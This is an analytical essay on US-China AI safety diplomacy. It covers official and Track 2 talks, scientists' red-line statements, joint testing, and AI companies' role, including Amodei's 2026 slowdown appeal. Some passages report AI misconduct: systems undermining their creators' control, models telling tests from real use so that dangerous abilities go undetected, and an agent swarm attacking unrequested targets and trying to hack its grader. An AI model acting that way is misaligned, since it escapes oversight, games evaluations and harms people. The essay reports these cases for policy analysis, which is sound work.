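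Afterwards each government published its own account. The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (State Council of China, 2024) called it "in-depth, professional and constructive". According to this account, China supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression".

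So each government told the public that it had confronted the other. The meeting was closed, but the delegations still had a public audience because both knew that their governments would describe the talks afterwards. The Geopolitechs analyst thought the coming US election gave the Americans a particular reason to raise misuse. The Americans were also thinking of audiences abroad. One official said before the talks that Washington would gain credibility with much of the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

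It is unclear how much the two sides said about safety. *MAD problem*, an article in The Economist, reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss it until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. That is hard to reconcile with the statements of both governments, which said they had exchanged views on AI risks. Diplomats tend to play down disagreements in such statements, but people who leave a disappointing meeting also have reasons to blame the other side.

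### Would informality have helped?

Ryan Hass, who runs the Brookings dialogue with Edelman and used to work on China at the White House, called the Geneva effort "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". In his view, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results, which diplomats should have aligned beforehand. Hass was not in government at the time, and China-US Focus refers to "months of preparations". Both accounts could be right. The presidents agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, but their foreign ministers only agreed to hold the meeting the following April, so officials may have spent months settling whether to meet and far less time on what to discuss.

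If Hass is right, ordinary diplomatic preparation might have been enough. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, recommended that the governments either authorise Track 2 talks or hold preliminary official meetings to clarify their aims and adjust their expectations. The two Chinese researchers evidently thought officials could do this as well as outsiders.

Informality alone would probably not have prevented the clash. The Geopolitechs analyst had heard much the same disagreement at several expert discussions in the preceding months. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and the limits of US export controls. Moving to Track 2 would not have guaranteed a more technical discussion either. Xu observed in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit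 From More Stakeholders* that most participants in such talks were foreign-policy and military professionals.

But the mismatch was already visible in those expert discussions before Geneva. Officials who knew about them could have predicted that the Chinese delegation would bring up chips, and planned for it. This supports linking unofficial talks to official ones more than it supports making the official ones less formal.

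Shanahan's group met in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva talks and planned to finalise its testing standards there, but the people in that series had been discussing AI since about 2018. Geneva was a first meeting, so comparing the two is unfair. It lasted seven hours with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024), or about 23 minutes per person before allowing for interpretation. The fair comparison would be with a fifth or sixth round of official talks, but the Biden administration did not hold a second round.

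More preparation or a less formal setting would not have removed the conflict over chips. Good preparation might have led the two governments to choose a narrower topic or postpone the meeting. Singer convenes Track 2 talks himself, and he still opposes any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. He thinks official talks have better prospects in 2026 because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic described the results as similar to his company's. In April 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks alarmed both governments, and they agreed to new official talks the next month. The governments' new fears seem to have mattered more than any change in the format of the talks.

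### Candour in 2026

Most of the people who vouch for the candour of the 2026 talks have a stake in them. Sacks and Shanahan take part in such talks, Sarah Beran is about to head an organisation that runs several, and Scott Kennedy's think tank runs others. All four are American. They may well be right, but the privacy they credit for the candour also makes their claim hard for outsiders to check.

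Sacks told NPR that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". Shanahan said that Chinese participants now acknowledge that their country is behind in some areas, while insisting that AI is too important not to discuss. This admission may serve China's interests, as the Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions as a result. The admission is also fairly public. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, said that leaders of China's top AI labs had been vocal for months about their shortage of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up.

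A cruder remark from an earlier meeting of Shanahan's group is better evidence of candour. During a discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans were shocked at a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he asked whether the loss was "One dead American?" The American who told DefenseScoop this story thought the question might have been a joke. Still, an official would probably not say it at a press conference, and the Americans learned from it that the two sides might have very different ideas of acceptable risk.

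People can also become less candid. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, defended official AI talks as a way to see China's successes and failures. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her adding that without talks the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese delegate who read that would have good reason to say less.

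### When private talk misleads

Critics argue that even private remarks are weak evidence of a state's intentions, because they don't commit it to anything. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggested in *MAD problem* that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and intended "to make the Americans look bad". Deniability might seem to make such remarks even less reliable, since nobody is held to account for a false assurance that they never officially gave.

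However, a performance meant to embarrass Washington needs an audience, so Fedasiuk's charge fits speeches at the United Nations better than remarks in a closed workshop. Cheap talk can also be informative when both sides want the listener to understand. For example, two militaries that hope to avoid an accidental clash gain nothing by lying about what they mean by "system". The objection still applies when they discuss whether they would let software choose targets, because they could gain a lot by lying about that.

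Another worry is that participants with close ties to their government, including many of the Chinese ones, are repeating its official positions. The Chinese experts whom the Geopolitechs analyst heard were mostly concerned about export controls and tended to prefer the United Nations as the forum for global rules, and Beijing made the same two points after Geneva.

But this doesn't show that anyone gave them instructions. The American experts' main question, whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, was also close to their own government's concerns. Scholars can agree with their government without taking orders from it, and Chinese engineers who cannot buy the best chips have their own reason to complain about export controls.

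The Americans are not wholly independent either. The US team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and was due to meet them again afterwards. The two sides differ in how independent they are, and probably also in how much they risk, since a Chinese professor who contradicts official policy in front of foreigners may have more to lose than an American one. Remler said only that Chinese technologists "sometimes" say what they think.

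A listener who recognises a script can still learn from it, because it shows what a ministry wants foreigners to hear and makes any departure from it worth noticing. The danger is mistaking a script for a personal opinion, or the reverse. Independence is not always an advantage, because a professor with no ties to the state may speak freely but have no idea what the army would accept.

Each side may also misjudge how much influence the other's delegates have, and this risk is harder to deal with. Americans may take a well-connected scholar's idea for a message from the Chinese leadership, and Chinese participants may assume that a retired general speaks for the Pentagon. Even honest, well-informed experts can misread their own government and mislead a foreign visitor. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support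 from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. Within days the two presidents had agreed to hold official talks on AI.

Delegates can also lose their influence when a new administration takes office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they didn't seem very interested. Chinese participants who had relied on people close to Biden's officials to learn what Washington wanted would have had to start again in 2025. Delegates can reduce the problem by saying whom they brief before and after a meeting, and their counterparts can ask people with different connections the same question. These steps have limits, because people can sincerely overestimate their own influence.

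A private remark therefore deserves weight if the speaker would know whether it is true, is free to say so, and has little to gain from misleading the listener. The listener also needs to know whose view it is and have some way to check it later. The same person can meet these conditions on one subject but not on another, as some invented examples show.

| Private remark | Reason to mislead | Possible check |
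|---|---|---|
| "This is what we mean by an autonomous weapon." | Slight, if both sides want to avoid accidents | Compare written definitions and apply them to test cases |
| "Our labs are two years behind yours." | Moderate, since seeming weak may win concessions | Test the models that those labs have released |
| "My ministry would accept advance notice of training runs." | Moderate, since the speaker may want to seem influential | See whether the ministry raises the idea in official talks |
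| "Our army would never let software choose a target." | Strong | Very difficult without inspection |

Repeated meetings make such checks more useful. If a participant has correctly predicted a ministry's position several times, others have some reason to believe the next prediction, at least until the minister changes.

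## What researchers bring to the talks

The main reason to invite scientists to talks on AI is that a private remark is more useful if the speaker knows the subject. A diplomat can report that her ministry worries about AI-designed viruses, but she probably has to ask someone else whether current models can help design one.

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the usual account of how such experts influence diplomacy. In 1992 he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share some values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas's best-known case was the clean-up of the Mediterranean Sea, where marine scientists from countries on poor terms with each other agreed about the pollution. The governments that did most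 about it tended to be those that had given these scientists a say.

A community like this could give talks on AI a common vocabulary, a shared reading of the evidence, and proposals specific enough to check. But Haas's case also suggests that agreement among scientists achieves little until governments involve them.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings that began in 2023, is the nearest thing to an epistemic community linking American and Chinese AI scientists. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The organisers' own history, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings.

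The founders first gathered their colleagues near Oxford on 31 October 2023 and called in general terms for coordinated action on safety research and governance. The Bletchley AI summit opened the next day, and the United States and China both signed a declaration there acknowledging that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The scientists probably deserve little credit for the declaration, since diplomats normally settle such texts before the delegations arrive.

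In Beijing in March 2024 they were much more specific. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu; and the head of research at ByteDance, which created TikTok. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five "red lines". No AI system should:

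- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to gain undue power or influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

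The scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to open world markets only to countries whose rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The next day they presented these proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose head took part.

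The group met in Venice in September 2024 and issued a statement. This time the signatories included a researcher from Anthropic and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways to verify claims by developers and states. They presented the statement to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

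In Shanghai in July 2025 they concentrated on deception, pointing to growing evidence that some existing AI systems have the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that an international body would help verify. The signatories now included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Hinton also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

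The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The scientists predicted that within a year, criminals and other attackers with minimal capacity would be able to mount some kinds of cyberattack that previously only states could carry out. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write those levels into a legal compact. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and for each leading country to build its own capacity to test models.

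The London proposals require much less trust than the Beijing red lines, because each country gains from testing its own models and screening its own laboratories' orders whatever the other does. But a country that gave up self-improving AI would be at a disadvantage if its rival carried on in secret.

The phrase "red lines" has spread since 2024. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in 2025. A year later, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, referred to that call in urging governments to limit AI that improves itself. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of his four priorities for AI, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. But the understanding that the American and Chinese governments reached that September included a dialogue and an incident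 channel but no prohibitions.

The lines are still hard to apply. Testers would first have to decide how much power is "undue" and how much help is "substantial". In July 2026 another group of experts, whose steering committee included all four founders of the Dialogues, still listed defining usable red lines as future research. AI has approached the line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks.

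### Shared words and shared evidence

Defining red lines is one item in the wider research agenda set out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) drew up the agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, who took part in a personal capacity. The lead writers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds, before and after a meeting in Singapore in May.

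Their glossary shows why a common vocabulary takes work. "Validation" means asking whether you built the right system, and "verification" means asking whether you built it correctly. Arms controllers use "verification" to mean checking that another state has kept its promise. An engineer and a diplomat could therefore both call for more verification and want different things.

The contributors found agreement partly by leaving out policy research and looking for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they learn. They compared these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information.

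The International AI Safety Report gives officials a shared account of the evidence. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the first edition drew on 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had full discretion over the text of the second edition, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations, so an American and a Chinese official can both cite a finding without endorsing a particular policy.

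Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This makes promises between states harder to check, because a good test result is weaker evidence that a country's models are safe, even if its government reports the result honestly.

China nominated an expert for the second edition. The United States had backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still reviewed it, but no Chinese company appears among the industry reviewers.

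### Testing models together

Government AI institutes have tested models together as well as writing documents. Joint testing can reveal disagreements that don't appear in a joint statement, because two institutes may both want "safe" models and still score the same answer differently.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third and latest published exercise, in which Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's tests, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages, used two other models as judges, and then had people review the results. They mainly wanted to find problems with the methods, not to rank the models. The network has since completed its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open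 questions in AI measurement* (2026).

This network's members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China does not belong, so the network's record provides little evidence about whether rivals could test models together. Even the United States has participated unevenly. It missed the third exercise, and NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

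The division of labour would also be a problem for rivals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model. China would hardly accept an exercise in which Americans did all the scoring, nor would the United States accept one scored entirely by China. Each side could instead run an agreed test on its own models and compare results, but it would then have to trust the other's figures.

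| | Experts from both countries? | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes | No officials among signatories up to 2025 | Officials met the scientists; CAICT staff signed in 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes | Declined to back it | Nominated an expert |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Yes | No contributors | CAICT staff contributed |
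| Joint testing network | No Chinese institute | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | Yes | Voted against it | Voted for it |

### Whom the scientists represent

Scientists at these meetings agree partly because of how organisers choose them. If the guests have already warned about extreme risks, a unanimous statement shows that some scientists in both countries hold this view, but not how many. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" there. He might have found less if the guests had included Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has dismissed their fears of an existential threat.

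Many employees of AI companies share this concern. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories are also self-selected, but they work on the systems in question.

Governments have different priorities from researchers. Before the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the dialogue, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. Scientists who agree on the dangers may therefore mislead each other about what their governments want.

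### Agreement that hides disagreement

A statement that everyone signs can still mean different things to its English and Chinese readers. In the English version of the London statement, "non-state actors" are individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI. In the official Chinese translation, they are actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a security ministry could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one, which matters because Washington has long accused Beijing of using such firms. The figures also differ, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English becoming hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

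"Loss of control" is a more important example. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". AI safety researchers usually use the phrase for systems that escape human direction. The analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that Xi necessarily meant the same thing. They pointed to an essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day earlier, in which human control also included preserving human judgement and power.

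Scientists can help by asking what a phrase would require in a particular case, such as a model that copies itself to another company's servers. They cannot settle who should inspect those servers, because that is a political question.

### What scientists may not be free to say

Some scientists also depend on their governments for jobs, funding or permission to travel. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a Chinese researcher signed a statement out of conviction, with official approval, or both, and they rarely learn who declined to sign. Governments can distrust the experts themselves. When the UN appointed its scientific panel, Ukraine abstained and expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

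Neither the Beijing nor the London statement mentions American export controls on chips or the use of AI by the two countries' armed forces. The scientists may have avoided these subjects because their governments would object, or because they wanted to agree on something. Either way, their agreement shows little about the subjects where the two states distrust each other most.

A signature is more informative when it goes against a government's or industry's apparent interest. Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which calls delayed release particularly important for models that anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best models of this kind. The signatures therefore suggest that the two men's concern is genuine, but do not commit Beijing to delaying any release.

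### Have the governments converged?

Documents that governments write for their own citizens help separate official views from scientists' views. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compares 44 government and company documents, leaving out international declarations. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden executive order that supplied many of the American positions.

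Chinese official thinking has moved closer to the scientists' concerns. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an updated Chinese risk framework that gives more attention to the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, though the framework is not binding. Chinese leaders also hear such warnings from experts in China. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later about losing control of AI that improves itself.

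The American government moved the other way in 2025, when Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). It returned to official talks with China in 2026. The scientists met in London just before the talks resumed, but the alarm over the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model also came just before then, and it gave both governments a reason to talk whether or not they had read the scientists' statement.

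## What companies bring, and why they may be distrusted

AI companies are worth inviting to talks between states mainly because they can test their models before anyone outside the company uses them. Anthropic could do this with its Mythos model, for example, while scientists could warn about AI-driven cyberattacks only in general terms. Caution is warranted mainly because these companies sell the technology and want a say in the rules for it.

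### What the companies know and control

Outside researchers mostly study models already on sale, while developers are working on newer ones. This gap matters more when progress speeds up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can see this inside one company before it shows in any product. If he is right, diplomats who take a year to agree on a test may find that the models it was designed for are obsolete.

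Companies also control the safeguards, such as which requests a model refuses. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, discusses a standoff in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which Anthropic kept its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The students thought this might look responsible but also exposed a failure of government, because protection depended on a private company's judgement. This dependence also complicates diplomacy. If Washington and Beijing negotiated over autonomous weapons, what the American side could do in practice would depend partly on its suppliers, at least until it found others.

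Developers are also often the first to learn of accidents. Amodei's main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

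The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026 will depend on companies. The victim of an attack may notice it first, but usually only the developer can look up what its agents were told to do. If the developer keeps quiet for a week, the American official using the channel may have nothing useful to tell Beijing.

Governments could reduce this dependence by testing more models themselves or by requiring companies to report incidents. Until they do, companies are more likely than university scientists to know things that officials don't, but they may not tell the truth about what they know.

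### Witness, party and lobbyist

Suppose an executive tells a closed meeting that her company's next model can find flaws in banking software. She is acting as an expert witness, and her listeners need to know whether she is right. If she adds that the company will hold the model back for 60 days while banks repair their systems, she is making a commitment, and they need to know whether the company will keep it. If she then argues that governments should license every model this capable, she is lobbying, and the rule may favour her company over smaller rivals that lack the lawyers and test results to get a licence.

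A company representative can make all of these statements in five minutes and support them with the same fact, but it is better to check each one in its own way than to believe all or none of them. Her listeners can test the model on banking software, or ask a competitor whether her claim about it is plausible. They can see whether the company releases the model early. They should judge the licensing proposal on its merits, because it may be good policy even though it suits her company, and they should hear from firms that would lose by it.

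### Geneva, 2023

The companies came closest to acting only as witnesses at two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, months before the US and Chinese governments held official talks there. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, led the meetings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that they met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions, and that governments knew about the talks. The subjects included misinformation, according to Firstpost (2024).

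ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to the news site DailyAI. A Tsinghua professor could not describe Tencent's safety tests from experience, as an OpenAI researcher could describe her own company's, so the Chinese participants may have learned more about American models than the Americans learned about Chinese ones. But people from state-backed institutions may have had better access to officials than Tencent's engineers would have had.

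All these accounts repeat one Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. They are good evidence that competing American companies were willing to meet with Chinese experts, but only weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

American companies also appeared at public events in this period. According to Concordia AI, representatives of Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft Research Asia attended a December 2023 forum on AI governance that Tsinghua helped to organise. Such events are easier to arrange than closed talks, but a company is unlikely to describe its worst incident in public.

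### Seoul, 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies acted as parties and made promises about their own conduct. The UK government announced these promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the opening day. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

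The companies promised to have people attack their own models to find weaknesses, as ITU recounts, and to protect their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They also promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by February 2025.

Zhipu signed even though China did not join the governments' statement at the summit. This suggests that a company can sometimes join an international arrangement before its government is ready to. Outsiders don't know whether Zhipu asked Beijing first. The signature committed only Zhipu, but it was consistent with its chief executive's decision to sign the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months earlier.

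As noted earlier, a civil society group found that only six of the sixteen met the commitments in full. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. These may be the six companies that the civil society group judged to have fallen short.

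More companies had signed in the meantime, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, are Chinese, and METR found no framework from either. A sceptic in Washington could conclude that Chinese companies sign and do nothing. But METR also found none from Mistral, which is French, or Inflection, which is American, so the political divide explains this only in part, at best.

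The count is also a limited measure of safety, because a company can publish an excellent framework and then ignore it. But unlike most private assurances, the commitments had a deadline and called for a published framework, so a small group with no official powers could find out who had kept their word. The signatories faced no penalty for failing, and the result suggests that embarrassment alone was not enough to make all of them comply.

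### The slowdown appeal of September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet. He used it to give evidence, make a promise and lobby, which is a large part of why it is hard to assess.

Amodei's evidence was his account of faster progress and of the OpenAI incident. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could report incidents and check whether Anthropic followed its own safety rules. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

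Amodei lobbied for action by governments and other companies. He wanted governments to require the same access at other leading companies. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where such coordination was legally difficult. He also wanted democracies to seek agreements with China.

ABC News lists his possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have each country test its models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The ban would need little trust, but the speed limit would need either a great deal of trust or very good inspection.

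Amodei's competitors backed him. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. He had already told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

Trump was not persuaded. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

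Beijing objected for different reasons. The essay had said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

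Chinese commentators went further. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University said testing and audits would slow newcomers more than the leaders, who could afford them. Liang Huaixin, a security researcher, saw the language of safety as an attempt to preserve American advantage. State media chose these experts, so their agreement shows little about how common the view is in China. But Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, was just as blunt in Fortune, calling the letter "self-serving editorializing" by a company whose lead was vanishing.

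Many American critics said similar things. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the rules it wants for itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere.

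### Was it a bid to protect a lead?

Facts supported the critics. Global Times noted that the essay came out a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and that the company had signed up for huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, and neither company had stopped to wait for the others.

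Amodei was also open about his interest in the American lead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presented this as a selling point to readers in Washington, and Chinese readers could see the motive too.

However, a company can want to keep its lead and also be frightened of what it is building. It can have good reasons not to slow down alone, since a competitor might overtake it. Bayes' rule can show how much the appeal should count, again with invented numbers. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Anthropic wants a slowdown mainly for safety or mainly to protect its position. A company with the first motive might publish such an appeal 80 percent of the time, and one with the second 60 percent, since the appeal helps it too. The listener's belief in the safety motive then rises only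 from 0.5 to about 0.57.

Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because they might find something embarrassing just as the company is trying to sell shares. If 60 percent of the first kind would let them in, but only 20 percent of the second, the belief rises from 0.57 to 0.8. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The support of Musk and Altman adds a little more evidence, because they have no reason to protect Anthropic's lead over their own companies. But they would gain if Anthropic slowed down, and all three would gain from rules that also slowed Chinese competitors.

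All this concerns companies' motives, but Beijing needed to know whether the United States would hold back. Trump's reply was much better evidence about that than anything Amodei could write.

The demand for chip controls could also make China value joint restraint less. In the game of restraint described earlier, a state that valued joint restraint at 4 would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 2/3 likely to do the same. If China expected a slowdown to leave it permanently behind, it might value joint restraint at only 3.5, and the threshold would rise to 4/5. If that value fell below 3, no amount of trust would persuade China to hold back. A defender of the plan could reply that China undervalues joint restraint, since an out-of-control swarm of agents would not stop at its border. This argument is reasonable, but Beijing is unlikely to accept it from a company that is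 also asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply.

Beijing seems to have rejected Amodei's package, but not safety as a topic for discussion. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, told Fortune before the summit that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. The summit then produced the official dialogue and the incident channel, but no slowdown.

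The essay might have served diplomacy better as two documents. An account of the OpenAI incident, without the passages on chips and Chinese power, would have given Guo less to object to. But it would also have been less useful in Washington, where Amodei had to show that slowing down would not mean losing to China. Any public appeal that has to persuade two rivals has this difficulty, which is a good reason for companies to present technical evidence in closed talks and argue for export controls elsewhere.

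Washington's next step left the companies largely in charge. On 29 September six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave foreign governments that suspected American companies of writing their own rules little reason to change their minds. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI. He welcomed the incident channel with China but still wanted the chip controls.

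### Whom do experts trust?

Ebner and her colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute tried to measure this suspicion. They conducted interviews and surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, technical experts, officials of international organisations, academics, and company and civil society staff. Respondents rated each type of organisation from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness, willingness to share safety information, alignment with the public interest, interest in collaboration and proactiveness.

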